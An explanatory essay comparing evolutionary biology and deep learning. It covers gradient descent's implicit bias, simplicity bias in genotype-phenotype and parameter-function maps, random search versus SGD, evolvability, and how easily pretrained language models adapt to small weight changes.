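If every eigenvalue is positive, this bias is temporary on the training examples because all the errors eventually disappear, although a pattern with a tiny eigenvalue may take too long to be practical. The bias can last on other inputs. If the two-weight network starts at zero and trains only on the input $(1, 0)$, with a target of 1, it ends with weights of $(1, 0)$ and so gives 0.9 on the other input. The loss does not involve that second input, and other weights would have fitted the first equally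 well while giving any other number on the second. Gradient descent's tendency to reach one of these solutions rather than another is an implicit bias. It resembles the evolution of a trait that has no effect on fitness but changes because it is genetically correlated with one that does.

This account's main weakness is that it assumes a fixed kernel. Jacot and colleagues proved that the kernel approaches a fixed limit for certain architectures as their layers become wider. *Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis of Deep Narrow Neural Networks* (2022) explains that training then generally converges if the loss is a convex (bowl-shaped) function of the outputs. But the kernels of ordinary networks can change a great deal during training, and networks rely on this when they learn staircase functions one bit at a time. $G$ also changes as a population evolves, so an early measurement of the kernel or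 $G$ may poorly predict what happens later.

### One equation for selection and learning

Steven Frank, an evolutionary biologist, wrote natural selection and machine learning in one form in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025). George Price's equation, from the early 1970s, divides the change in a population's average trait into two parts:

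$$\bar{w}\,\Delta\bar{z} = \mathrm{Cov}(w, z) + \mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)$$

Here $w$ is an individual's fitness and $z$ is its trait. The covariance is the effect of selection, which raises the average trait if individuals with a high $z$ leave more offspring. The last term is the effect of differences between parents and their offspring. If fitness rises roughly in proportion to the traits, the covariance becomes a matrix of variances multiplied by a selection gradient, as in Lande's equation.

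Frank's general law for a change in parameters $\theta$ is

$$\Delta\theta = Mf + b + \xi$$

In this equation, $f$ is the force towards better performance, and the metric $M$ rescales that force in each direction. Here $M$ is more general than the matrix of mutational variance, and $f$ is not a network's output. The term $b$ is unrelated to developmental bias and covers changes such as momentum, in which an update partly repeats earlier ones. The last term, $\xi$, is noise.

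Natural selection, SGD and many other methods are special cases. For selection, the metric is a matrix of variances and covariances. For ordinary gradient descent on the weights, it is the step size, which is the same in every direction. Newton's method uses the inverse of the Hessian, which cancels the differences in curvature, so it removes both errors in a single step on the loss with curvatures of 10 and 0.1. The preference for steep directions therefore depends on both the loss and the metric.

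Sharing this form doesn't show that evolution and gradient descent have similar biases, because so many procedures share it. The biases depend on what the metric contains and where it comes from. A population inherits its $G$ and can change it only by evolving, but an engineer can change a network's metric by choosing a different optimiser. Song and his colleagues measured how far Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step for each weight separately, moved a transformer's weights for a given gradient. Without momentum, Adam's effective step size averaged 0.03 in the dominant directions and 0.47 in the others, while ordinary gradient descent had the same step size in both.

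## Does the restriction come from the search or from the space searched?

Switching from gradient descent to Adam changes how a network's weights move, but the parameter-function map stays the same. That map may give some functions far more weight settings than others. If so, even an unbiased search would keep finding the same few functions, and gradient descent would not be the reason. Biologists face the same problem when they ask why a lineage has one form and not another. Selection may have favoured the form, or the genotype-phenotype map may have produced it so often that evolution was likely to reach it.

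### Why simple outcomes are common

Martin, Camargo and Louis (2024), in *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection*, explain the effect with monkeys typing at random. Suppose the keyboard has $M$ keys and the goal is the text "010101..." with 1,000 characters. A monkey typing the text directly succeeds with probability $1/M^{1000}$. A monkey typing into a programming language needs only a 21-character program that prints "01" 500 times, so its chance is $1/M^{21}$. A text with no pattern has no such short program. Genes are more like a program than a finished text, because development carries out their instructions.

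The length of the shortest program that produces an output is the output's Kolmogorov complexity. In 2018 Kamaludin Dingle, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis derived an upper limit on how often random inputs produce an output $x$, for a broad class of maps from inputs to outputs:

$$P(x) \le 2^{-a\tilde{K}(x) + b}$$

Here $\tilde{K}(x)$ is an estimate of the complexity of $x$, usually based on how far a computer can compress it, and $a$ and $b$ are constants for the map. If $a = 1$, every extra bit of complexity halves the limit, so 20 extra bits lower it by a factor of about a million. The limit prevents complex outputs from being common, though simple outputs can still be rare. Researchers call this simplicity bias.

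Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Ocklenburg and Mundorf*, summarise their evidence for this bias in protein complexes, RNA and a network of genes. In protein complexes, the bias makes symmetrical structures much more likely, because repeated bonds take less information to describe. RNA molecules of 126 nucleotides have about $10^{12}$ possible coarse shapes. Martin and colleagues report that a database of working RNA molecules contains 68 of these shapes, all among the 96 that random sequences produce most often. Selection still mattered, because a random sequence with the right shape would rarely do a useful job, but it seems to have acted on only a tiny part of the possible shapes.

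### Dawkins's biomorphs

To look beyond molecules, Martin and colleagues studied biomorphs, branching figures that Richard Dawkins used in *The Blind Watchmaker* to show how selection can build complicated forms in small steps. A biomorph has nine genes, each a whole number. Eight set the directions and lengths of its lines, and the ninth sets how many stages it grows in. The researchers allowed seven values for each of the first eight genes and eight for the ninth, and drew all 46,118,408 resulting biomorphs. They counted drawings that matched on a 30-by-30 grid as the same form.

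Of about 10 million figures, some 9 million came from only two genotypes each, while the most common came from more than a million. Genes with no effect explain much of the difference. A figure that stops growing after three stages uses only five of the eight line genes. The other three can take any value, which gives $7^3 = 343$ genotypes for one figure. Reversing the sign of every sideways gene only swaps the two halves of a symmetrical figure, which doubles the total to 686. A figure with five or more stages uses all eight line genes, and only two genotypes produce it. Figures with fewer stages also have fewer lines, so the common figures tend to be the simple ones. The bias towards simple figures remained when the researchers fixed the ninth gene at eight, so unused genes are not the whole explanation.

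They then simulated competition between a common variant and a fitter one. A population of 500 started with one form, and only two other forms could survive, both fitter than the original. The fitter of the two was also the rarer, since mutations produced the other one about 50 times as often. With a mutation rate of 0.0001 per gene, the whole population had about 0.45 mutations per generation, so the common variant would appear about once in 230 generations and the rare one about once in 12,000. For every combination of fitness advantages the researchers tried, the common variant usually took over before the rare one had appeared even once, so the rare variant's higher fitness had no effect. Population geneticists use the term arrival bias for the effect of such unequal rates on evolution.

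The researchers chose conditions that favor this effect. No single mutation could turn the common variant into the rarer, fitter one, and mutations were scarce. In a population 1,000 times larger, the rare variant would appear about every 12 generations, and its advantage would matter much more. Martin and colleagues also point out that most of the figures Dawkins illustrated are complex and have very few genotypes each, so there is little bias among them. And because complex figures greatly outnumber simple ones, a random mutation may well produce some complex figure, even though any particular one is unlikely.

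### Simplicity bias in networks

Camargo and Louis also wrote the 2018 paper that named the parameter-function map, together with Guillermo Valle Pérez. They reported that randomly chosen weights give some functions many orders of magnitude more often than others, and that a function's probability falls roughly exponentially as its complexity rises. Louis co-wrote all the studies of simplicity bias described so far, in biology and in networks, so the similarity between the two fields is weaker evidence than it would be if separate groups had found it. But other researchers have found simplicity bias in networks too. According to *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026), Damien Teney and colleagues showed in 2024 that most random weight settings give functions of a characteristic complexity, which is often low.

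Spare units in a network have much the same effect as a biomorph's unused genes. Suppose a hidden unit has 20 incoming and 10 outgoing weights, and each weight can be $-1$, $0$ or $1$. If all the outgoing weights are zero, the unit has no effect, so its incoming weights can take any of $3^{20}$, or about 3.5 billion, combinations without changing the function the network computes. If a function needs only a few of the network's units, each spare unit multiplies the number of weight settings that produce the function by a factor like this.

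To separate this bias from that of the training procedure, let $P_0(f)$ be the probability that random weights compute the function $f$. A search that simply picked at random among the weight settings that fit the training data would end at $f$ with probability

$$P_{\text{random}}(f) = \frac{P_0(f)}{\sum_{g\ \text{fits the data}} P_0(g)}$$

if $f$ fits, and never otherwise. The architecture is biased if $P_0$ is uneven. Gradient descent adds a bias of its own if it reaches functions with probabilities that differ from $P_{\text{random}}$.

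In 2021 Chris Mingard, Valle Pérez and others argued that SGD comes close to $P_{\text{random}}$, which would make the architecture responsible for most of the preference. Critics replied that this argument relied on an approximation for infinitely wide networks. In 2025 Mingard, Louis and others reported that networks did worse on new data when set up in a "chaotic" regime, where small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer and the simplicity bias is weaker. The result suggests that the bias of the map matters, but doesn't show how much gradient descent adds.

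### Guess-and-check

The most direct way to tell whether the restriction comes from the search or the space is to replace gradient-based training with random search. In guess-and-check, a researcher draws all the weights at random, keeps the network only if it makes no mistakes on the training examples, and repeats. This method uses no gradients, so whatever the kept networks have in common comes from the architecture, the data and the distribution of the random weights.

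Guess-and-check can work well in theory. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* bounds its error using the probability $p$ that a random network computes the target function. If $p$ is one in a million, the search will make about a million guesses before it draws the target. Suppose all those guesses are wrong on 10 per cent of inputs. Each one then passes a test of $n$ examples with probability $0.9^n$. With 100 examples, about 27 of them would pass, so the search would probably stop at a wrong function. With 200 examples, the expected number that pass is below 0.001. A simple target has a larger $p$, so it needs fewer examples.

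Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, extended this kind of result from weights with a limited set of values to weights that can take any value in a range. Suppose that a network of width $w$ and depth $d$ can closely match the target, and that the random search uses a larger network of width $W$ and depth $D$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the probability of a wrong answer on a new input is at most about

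$$\frac{wdWD}{n}$$

For a target that needs a width of 5 and a depth of 3, inside a network of width 100 and depth 10, the numerator is 15,000, while the larger network has about 100,000 weights. The bound is lower than the weight count would suggest because the small network fits inside the large one in a huge number of ways. But it guarantees nothing until there are many thousands of examples, and it doesn't show whether gradient descent would do better.

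Experiments are harder, because guess-and-check soon becomes impractical. A random yes-or-no function gets 16 training examples right on average once in 65,536 tries, and 32 examples right once in about four billion. Chiang and colleagues nevertheless used guess-and-check in *Loss landscapes are all you need* (2022) to argue for the volume hypothesis, which holds that, among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that do well on new data take up much more of the space than those that do poorly. They found that random networks and networks trained by SGD did about equally well on new images if their normalised losses were similar, and concluded that the bias of SGD was only a secondary effect.

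Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, showed that this result depended on SGD's starting weights. They used LeNet, a small image network, and 16 pictures of the digits 0 and 7 from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They collected 2,000 networks trained by SGD and 2,000 with random weights, all of which classified the 16 pictures correctly. When SGD started with weights between $-1$ and $1$, as in the earlier study, its networks averaged 83.6 per cent accuracy on new images, and the random networks averaged 82.8 per cent. With a standard initialisation, which uses smaller weights, SGD averaged 96.3 per cent.

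The size of the weights affects SGD but not guess-and-check. In this kind of network, multiplying a layer's weights by a positive number changes the size of the outputs but not which digit the network picks. SGD also depends on the size of the outputs, which grows with the weights. If the correct digit's output is 20 higher than the other's, the slope of the loss with respect to that gap is about two billionths, so training nearly stops once the answers are right. If it is 0.2 higher, the slope is about 0.45 and training continues to widen the gap. In networks that kept training this way, the boundary between the two digits was farther from the training images, and these networks did better on new images.

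Peleg and Hein also changed the size of the network. Making it wider improved the networks that SGD found but made little difference to the random ones, which points to a bias in SGD. Making it deeper harmed both similarly, which points to the architecture. They did not claim that depth is always harmful, and their experiments used at most 32 training images.

### What happens with more data

A 2026 study by Yang, Zhang and others in *npj Artificial Intelligence* supported the volume hypothesis. They used methods from molecular simulation to estimate how much of the weight space gave each level of performance on new data. Among weight settings with low training loss, the most common level was often at least as good as that of carefully trained networks. In one example, this advantage disappeared when the network was wide enough.

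Pakman and colleagues noticed that this study had used much more training data than Peleg and Hein, and tested whether the amount of data explained the disagreement. They trained networks to sort MNIST digits and Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures, into ten classes, with 30, 300 or 600 training images. Every weight was either $-1$ or $1$, but their base network had 75,958 weights and therefore $2^{75{,}958}$ possible settings. Guess-and-check would never have found one that fitted 600 images.

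They used the Wang-Landau algorithm instead, which physicists invented to count the states of a system at each energy. Here it estimates $g$, the relative number of networks with each combination of training and test accuracy. It walks through the space by flipping a few weights at a time, accepts each move with probability

$$\min\left(1, \frac{g_{\text{old}}}{g_{\text{new}}}\right)$$

and raises its estimate of $g$ for wherever it lands. This makes it less likely to return to combinations it has already visited often. Suppose one combination has 1,000 times as many networks as another. The walk will visit both equally often only once its estimate for the first is 1,000 times as high, so equal visits mean that the estimates are about right. The longest run took nearly a billion steps.

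Among networks that got every training image right, the counts rose to a sharp peak at one level of test accuracy. Pakman and colleagues took that peak as the result of random sampling, since a random draw would almost certainly land near it. They compared it with networks of the same design trained by gradient descent. The results for the base network were:

| Training images | Random sampling | Gradient descent | Gap in points | Ratio of error rates |
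|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 | 1.7 |
| MNIST, 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 | 2.0 |
| MNIST, 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 | 2.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 | 1.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 | 1.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 | 1.4 |

The gap in accuracy shrank as the data grew, and Pakman and colleagues conclude that gradient descent's own bias matters most when data are scarce. The example of the million guesses gives one reason to expect this, since more training examples eliminate more of the wrong functions that a random search might pick. But between 300 and 600 images, the gap grew in four of the twelve combinations of three network designs, two image collections and two versions of gradient descent. On MNIST, the ratio of error rates also rose with more data. Random networks made 1.7 times as many mistakes as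 trained ones with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600. On Fashion-MNIST the ratio fell, which supports their conclusion.

The largest data set had just 600 images, so we can only guess whether the gap would close with tens of thousands. Networks with weights of $-1$ and $1$ are also unusual and need a special training method. The researchers used the Adam optimiser with BinaryConnect, which keeps ordinary weights in the background and rounds them to $-1$ or $1$ when the network computes, so their "gradient descent" differs from the plain version. They say they aimed to isolate a geometric effect, not to model large-scale training.

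More data can also change which function a network prefers. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the labels. The total length is the number of bits needed to describe the function plus the bits needed to correct its predictions on $N$ examples. Suppose that a shortcut, such as judging a bird by the water behind it, takes 100 bits to describe and wastes 0.5 bits per image, while judging by the bird's shape takes 600 bits and wastes 0.1. The shortcut gives the shorter total until

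$$100 + 0.5N = 600 + 0.1N, \qquad N = 1{,}250$$

In tests on coloured digits, trained networks switched between features in the order this account predicts. So a network that ignores a feature may use it when trained on a different amount of data, even with the same architecture and optimiser. The account doesn't separate the effect of the search from that of the space searched, because a function's description length depends on the whole learner.

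### Changing only one part

Guess-and-check can separate the optimiser's effect from the architecture's because it changes only the search and keeps the architecture, the data and the requirement to fit the data the same. If two searches then end at different functions, the difference must come from the search. Peleg and Hein's change to the starting weights separated the two effects almost as well, since it altered SGD's results but left the accuracy of random sampling about the same.

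Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, changed part of the architecture instead. They optimized the activation function, the fixed nonlinear function in each unit, by repeatedly training networks and adjusting its shape to improve results on held-out examples. For classifying images, the best shapes were close to the ReLU and gave little improvement. For predicting a digit's value as a number, and for 16 tabular datasets, new shapes did better, and the networks that used them learned more complex functions. Designers can therefore change the simplicity bias of ReLU networks, and that bias can hurt performance. This experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the architecture as well as guess-and-check does, because a new activation function also changes the gradients. Evidence from untrained networks, which have had no gradient steps, supports the view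 that the architecture is enough to produce the bias.

In random sampling, how much of the space a function takes up depends on how the weights are drawn, and there is no single correct way to draw them. Biologists face a similar problem in defining unbiased variation. Peleg and Hein got similar results from several distributions. However, greater width did not help their random networks, while it did help the binary networks of Pakman and colleagues. These comparisons also cover only functions that fit the training data, so they test for an implicit bias and do not explain why training fails to lower the loss, as happens on the longer parity problems.

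Biologists can rarely run an experiment like this. They would have to make random genomes, keep those that grew into animals as well adapted as the living ones, and check whether the survivors had the same forms. But random DNA doesn't grow into an animal, and the genomes of living animals have already been through selection. The study of bacterial stripe circuits came closer than most studies of living things, but every mutant differed by only a few changes from a circuit people had designed.

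Simulated gene networks should make it possible to test whether a restriction comes from the search or from the space searched, but the two can still be hard to separate. Friedman, Tkačik and colleagues (2026), in *From the possible to the optimal*, used gradient descent to optimise simulated networks of four genes that set up patterns along an embryo. They started from 200 random settings for each version of the task. When they required only that the activity of the four genes indicate a cell's position, the networks produced many different patterns. When they also required the pattern to keep its proportions in embryos of different lengths, 67 networks fully succeeded, and 50 of those produced similar patterns.

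Friedman and colleagues suggest that there may be few good solutions to such a demanding task, or many that gradient descent seldom reaches. They say they did not distinguish between these possibilities, and that the available gradient-free methods are too slow to sample thousands of networks and have their own biases. The Wang-Landau algorithm might help because it counts solutions of every quality instead of looking for the best one. The model of Friedman and colleagues has only 60 parameters, far fewer than the networks of Pakman and colleagues, but each step would require simulating about 100 embryos with random noise.

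## What makes an organism or a pretrained network easy to adapt?

Evolution usually modifies genomes that already build working animals, and engineers often modify networks already trained on a large amount of data. In both cases, the available variants depend on the starting point, and some starting points seem to have many more useful variants nearby than others.

### The capacity to improve by chance

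*Complex Adaptations and the Evolution of Evolvability* (Wagner and Altenberg, 1996) defines evolvability as the ability of random variations to sometimes produce improvement. The paper draws partly on computer science, where programmers had tried to improve software by mutation and selection, with mixed success. A random change to ordinary program code nearly always breaks the program, and stronger selection doesn't prevent this. Whether small random changes can improve a solution depends on how the programmer encodes it. In an organism, the genotype-phenotype map plays the role of this encoding.

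Wagner and Altenberg distinguished variation, the differences among individuals alive now, from variability, the tendency to produce differences. A colony of identical bacteria has no heritable variation, so its G matrix contains only zeros, but new mutations may soon give it plenty. Hansen and Houle's formula for evolvability measures how well a population can respond to selection with the variation it already has, while Wagner and Altenberg's concept also covers the variation its descendants could produce.

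Modularity should improve evolvability. In a modular genotype-phenotype map, each gene mostly affects traits that work together and has little effect on the rest. Suppose a mutation improves one trait but also changes ten unrelated ones, with an independent 50% chance of harming each. It will leave all ten unharmed about once in 1,000 times. If it changes only two unrelated traits, it will leave both unharmed one time in four.

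### Facilitated variation

In *The Plausibility of Life* (2005), Marc Kirschner and John Gerhart asked how small, random genetic changes could lead to complex and useful new traits. According to *Facilitated Variation*, they answered that an organism's construction biases both the kind and the amount of variation that mutations cause. They based this theory of how animals become evolvable on several features of cells and embryos.

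Animals share core processes that have changed little over hundreds of millions of years, such as how cells divide, move and send signals. According to *Animal models and conserved processes*, Kirschner and Gerhart thought new traits arise mainly when mutations change how an organism regulates these processes. This takes fewer mutations than building a trait from nothing.

Such changes are easy because of what Kirschner and Gerhart called weak linkage. A signal in an embryo often just switches on a response that the receiving cells can already carry out. A protein that makes a patch of tissue become nerve cells, for example, doesn't contain instructions for building them. If a mutation makes the embryo release that protein somewhere else, the whole response can move with it. *Biphasic patterns of diversification and the emergence of modules* proposes that the parts within each core process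 became more tightly linked during evolution, which turned the processes into modules that embryos could reuse in many combinations.

Embryos also divide into compartments, regions in which different combinations of regulatory genes are active. A mutation can therefore change a process in one region without changing it in another. Bats, for example, have very long fingers but short toes, although both develop in much the same way.

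Finally, some processes are exploratory, meaning they generate many possibilities and keep the ones that work. For example, developing nerve cells send out extensions, and many of the cells that fail to connect with a muscle die. The growth of blood vessels, which Kaznatcheev and Kording use as an example of somatic adaptation, is also exploratory.

A growing limb shows how these features work together. Suppose a mutation lengthens the bones of a leg. Muscle cells migrate into the limb bud from the trunk and arrange themselves around whatever skeleton is forming. Nerves extend until they reach the muscles, and blood vessels branch until the tissue has enough oxygen. The mutation can therefore produce a longer leg that works, without separate mutations to lengthen the muscles, nerves and vessels. Similarly, a well-formed extra finger usually has its own nerves and blood vessels, even though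 no human population has evolved six-fingered hands.

The limb example makes it plausible that many mutations produce workable legs. It doesn't show how many produce better ones, which is what Wagner and Altenberg's definition requires. Kirschner and Gerhart mainly brought together existing observations of cells and embryos. Those observations better explain how development accommodates a change than how often a change is useful.

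### Can selection favour future usefulness?

Natural selection favours individuals that do well now. A mutation whose only benefit is to make later mutations more useful gives its carrier no immediate advantage, so it may disappear by chance, and selection will remove it if it harms the carrier. Sexual reproduction adds a difficulty, because it can separate a gene that promotes useful mutations from the mutations it has promoted.

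One explanation for evolvability is that it can be a by-product of traits that are useful now. Blood vessels that grow towards oxygen-starved tissue help every embryo whose tissues grow unevenly, whether or not its lineage later evolves longer legs. Protein experiments support this idea. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory*, a review, describes one in which researchers selected some populations strongly for yellow fluorescence before selecting for a new colour. Proteins from those populations folded more reliably, so they tolerated mutations better and evolved the new colour faster.

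Selection can also act on whole lineages over longer periods. Akst reports in *Evolvability, observed* that the most successful strains in a long-running *E. coli* experiment were those with the greatest potential to adapt further. In *Experimental evolution of evolvability* (2025), Barnett, Meister and Rainey made a lineage's survival depend on how readily it could produce a particular variant.

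The researchers used the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, which evolves back and forth between two forms in an unshaken tube of broth. One form makes a lot of cellulose and builds a floating mat, where it gets oxygen. The mat creates conditions that favour mutants without the extra cellulose. These mutants use up the oxygen in the broth, which favours mat-builders again. The researchers started each tube from a single colony of one form, waited three or six days, and looked for the other form. If they found it, they used one colony of it to start the next tube. If not, they counted the lineage as extinct and replaced it with a copy of a surviving one. They ran four groups of eight lineages for about three years.

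In two of the groups, mutations disabled DNA repair and raised the mutation rate of the whole genome at least 300-fold. In a third, every lineage died out at the 48th switch. The remaining group lasted for 80 switches, and one of its lineages evolved a gene that mutated extremely often while the rest of the genome mutated at the normal rate.

That gene contains the seven-letter sequence GGTGCCC. When a cell copies its DNA, the strands can slip and add or drop a copy of the sequence. Cells read a gene three letters at a time, so one extra copy shifts the reading of everything after it and disables the protein, and the bacterium then makes cellulose. Losing the extra copy restores the protein, and so does gaining two more, because $3 \times 7 = 21$ is a multiple of three. The more copies there are, the more often the strands slip. In bacteria with five extra copies, mutations that shifted the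 reading of this gene were more than 10,000 times as common as in the ancestor. The share of lineages that died at each switch fell from 26 per cent to 10 per cent once this kind of mutation became common.

Each step towards this arrangement had an immediate benefit. Before the sequence began to multiply, the gene and the DNA just in front of it acquired 24 mutations, each of which produced the form the bacteria needed at the time. Some of these mutations made cells read the gene up to 30 times as often as the ancestor did, and heavily used genes tend to mutate more. The ability to switch quickly therefore began as a side effect, and it became common because lineages that had it survived and replaced those without it.

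Barnett and colleagues then put 32 lineages that had one extra copy under tougher conditions, with populations 30 times smaller and only a day for each switch. Most lineages made the first switch by losing the extra copy, and all of these died at the next one. The lineages that gained copies survived and had eight extra copies on average after ten switches.

The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's press release, *Insights into Evolutionary Dynamics*, presents the results as a challenge to the view that evolution has no foresight. The paper more cautiously describes natural selection as blind and says that mutation only appears to anticipate the environment. The bacteria were well prepared because the researchers required the same two forms again and again. The switch also brought a more general benefit. Switches caused by the repeated sequence came with additional mutations 21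 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for other switches, and at least some of those mutations improved growth. The researchers think that bacteria that switched early had more time to adapt in other ways.

The paper describes its selection regime as contrived and says that such strict selection on lineages is probably rare in nature, though disease-causing bacteria that face an immune system may experience something like it. The result supports evolvability more than facilitated variation, because the useful bias comes from errors in copying DNA and not from development. For the same reason, the bias wouldn't count as a developmental constraint under the 1985 definition.

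### Small changes to a trained network

Engineers usually pretrain a language model to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of examples for a particular task. If one compares weights to genes, the pretrained weights are the starting genotype, and one can ask how easily small changes improve it.

Early evidence came from restricting the changes. In 2020 Armen Aghajanyan and colleagues fine-tuned networks with the rule

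$$\theta = \theta_0 + Pz$$

where $\theta_0$ is the pretrained weights, $P$ is a fixed random matrix and $z$ is a short list of numbers, the only thing that training could change. With 200 numbers in $z$, a network with more than 100 million weights got 90 per cent of the performance of ordinary fine-tuning on a test of whether two sentences mean the same. The smallest adequate length of $z$ is called the task's intrinsic dimension.

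Edward Hu and colleagues introduced a more practical method, LoRA, in 2021. It leaves each weight matrix $W$ unchanged and adds a product of two thin matrices, $\Delta W = BA$. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 8, $B$ and $A$ together contain 65,536, or 1/256 as many. LoRA often does about as well as changing all the weights.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, restricted the change even further. At each layer, they added one list of numbers to the network's internal state, the same for every input. On 17 tasks and 18 language models, accuracy rose from 62.0 per cent to 74.6 per cent on average, compared with 74.5 per cent for LoRA. In one model, their method trained about 40,000 numbers and LoRA trained 9.2 million. Because the added numbers do not depend on the input, only the pretrained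 network can distinguish one question from another. Gröger and colleagues conclude that the network already had the ability and needed only a small adjustment to use it.

This resembles weak linkage, since a simple signal sets off a complicated response, but the evidence for a single shared push is less clear. In a network fine-tuned with LoRA, keeping only the average of the changes across inputs preserved 85 per cent of the improvement, while removing the average and keeping the rest preserved 61 per cent. The average is therefore enough for most of the improvement but isn't necessary for it. The average also worked less well for arbitrary rules, such as a letter cipher, which the network could not have learned in pretraining.

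Fine-tuning normally uses gradients, while Wagner and Altenberg's definition concerns random changes. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, tested random changes directly. They added small random numbers to all the weights of a pretrained model and measured how often this improved its score on a task by at least some margin $m$:

$$\delta(m) = P\big[s(\theta + \varepsilon) \ge s(\theta) + m\big]$$

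Here $s$ is the score and $\varepsilon$ is the random change. $\delta$ comes close to measuring Wagner and Altenberg's evolvability. In a family of models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights, $\delta$ rose steadily with size. The changes that most improved one task tended to harm others.

Gan and Isola turned this into a method of adaptation. They made up to 5,000 randomly altered copies of a pretrained network, kept the 50 that did best on a small set of examples, and combined their answers by vote. On most tasks, this did at least as well as standard training methods that used the same amount of computing. It achieved almost nothing on untrained networks and little on small pretrained ones. Guess-and-check from random weights, by contrast, becomes impractical with more than a few dozen examples.

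A specialist here is any model that scores better on a test, and many of the improvements were superficial. On a set of school mathematics problems, a model with three billion weights gained 19.0 points from questions it had already solved but answered in the wrong format, and 12.3 points from questions it had previously got wrong.

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, raised a more serious objection. They reproduced the gains, then left every weight unchanged and gave each copy of the model its own fixed set of random numbers, which they added to its final scores for each possible next token. This made each copy slightly more likely to choose some tokens than others. After the same selection and voting, a model with seven billion weights rose from 63.3 to 81.3 per cent on a mathematics test, while altering all its weights raised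 it to 74.7 per cent. The two methods did not differ significantly in 22 of 28 combinations of model and task.

Dufour and colleagues say that the gains do not require useful structure near the pretrained weights, though their results do not rule it out. Voting can't explain $\delta$, because Gan and Isola measured it on single altered models. But a random change that mainly shifts the model's preference for certain words could raise $\delta$ without giving the model any new way to solve a problem. So the measurement shows that large pretrained models are easy to improve on these tests, but gives little evidence about what inside them makes this possible.

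### Training that makes later learning harder

Training can also make a network less adaptable. In *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2024), Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues trained an image network to tell two kinds of object apart, then trained it on a long sequence of new pairs without resetting the weights. With one choice of settings, accuracy on new pairs fell from 89 per cent on an early pair to 77 per cent on the 2,000th, about the same as a network with no hidden layers. As training went on, more units stopped responding to any input and the weights grew larger.

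Dohare and his colleagues largely prevented the decline by continually replacing a few little-used units with new random ones. This supports Erden and Faltings' argument that ordinary training does not renew the variety a network starts with. But the experiment used thousands of small, separate tasks, so its results may not apply to fine-tuning a large model once.

In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), Jacob Springer and colleagues fine-tuned versions of a one-billion-weight model that had received different amounts of pretraining. After fine-tuning, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did more than 2 per cent worse on several tests than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion. They found that longer pretraining had made the model more sensitive to any change in its weights, so fine-tuning did more damage to what it had already learned.

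This is consistent with the finding that useful changes become more common as models get larger. Gan and Isola compared models of different sizes, whereas Springer and his colleagues varied the length of pretraining and kept the size the same. But it does mean that a lower pretraining loss doesn't guarantee an easily adapted model, just as a fitter organism is not necessarily more evolvable.

### The same picture from two networks

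Two networks that compute the same function can respond very differently to small changes in their weights, much as two RNA sequences that fold into the same shape can fold into different shapes after a single mutation. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) argues that how a network was found affects which of the networks computing the same function it turns out to be.

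Their example comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A small network drew each picture by computing each pixel's colour from its position. Users saw 15 pictures and picked the ones they liked, and the program mutated the networks behind them to make the next 15. Mutations could change weights or add units and connections. One network that users found this way draws a skull.

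The researchers rewrote this network in ordinary layers without changing what it computed. They then trained the same architecture from random weights by SGD to reproduce the picture. The two skulls look the same. To see how each network produced its skull, they plotted every unit's activity across the whole picture. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers, and some units corresponded to features such as the eyes or mouth. The trained network had a patchwork of patterns that became symmetrical only in the final layer.

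Kumar and colleagues also changed one weight at a time. Changing some weights in the evolved network opened the mouth or closed an eye, while changing a weight in the trained network only distorted the picture. They call the trained network's representation fractured, because it handles the two halves of the face separately, and entangled, because changes that should be independent affect each other. They call the opposite a unified, factored representation.

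The comparison doesn't isolate gradient descent as the cause, because the evolved network also started small and grew, people chose its ancestors, and nobody was aiming for a skull. Users were also selecting lineages, much as Barnett and his colleagues did, since a picture whose mutants were all ugly would have had few descendants. In earlier work that Kumar and colleagues cite, the same evolutionary algorithm produced larger and messier networks when its goal was to match a particular picture, so they suspect that aiming at a fixed target matters more than using gradients.

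Other evidence also points to the architecture. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the evolved network's sparse wiring, gave most of its weights new random values and trained it with gradients. The trained network was partly symmetrical inside. Removing duplicate units also helped, but only at certain depths; shallower and deeper networks did worse. Their measure of order is the share of weights that can change while another AI model still recognises the picture. A weight that does nothing would pass this test, so the measure partly reflects robustness rather than useful variation.

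Replacing the human users with AI models gave an intermediate result. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) describes a skull produced this way. Its network was less fractured than the one trained by SGD, but had no neat controls for the mouth or eyes.

Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models are fractured too, but their evidence is indirect. For instance, GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers but failed with chickens, ducks and geese, in three trials of each. This fits the idea of separate mechanisms for counting different things, though a single unreliable mechanism might make the same mistakes. GPT-4 got these sums right, but the researchers accept that correct answers alone can't show whether its counting is unified.

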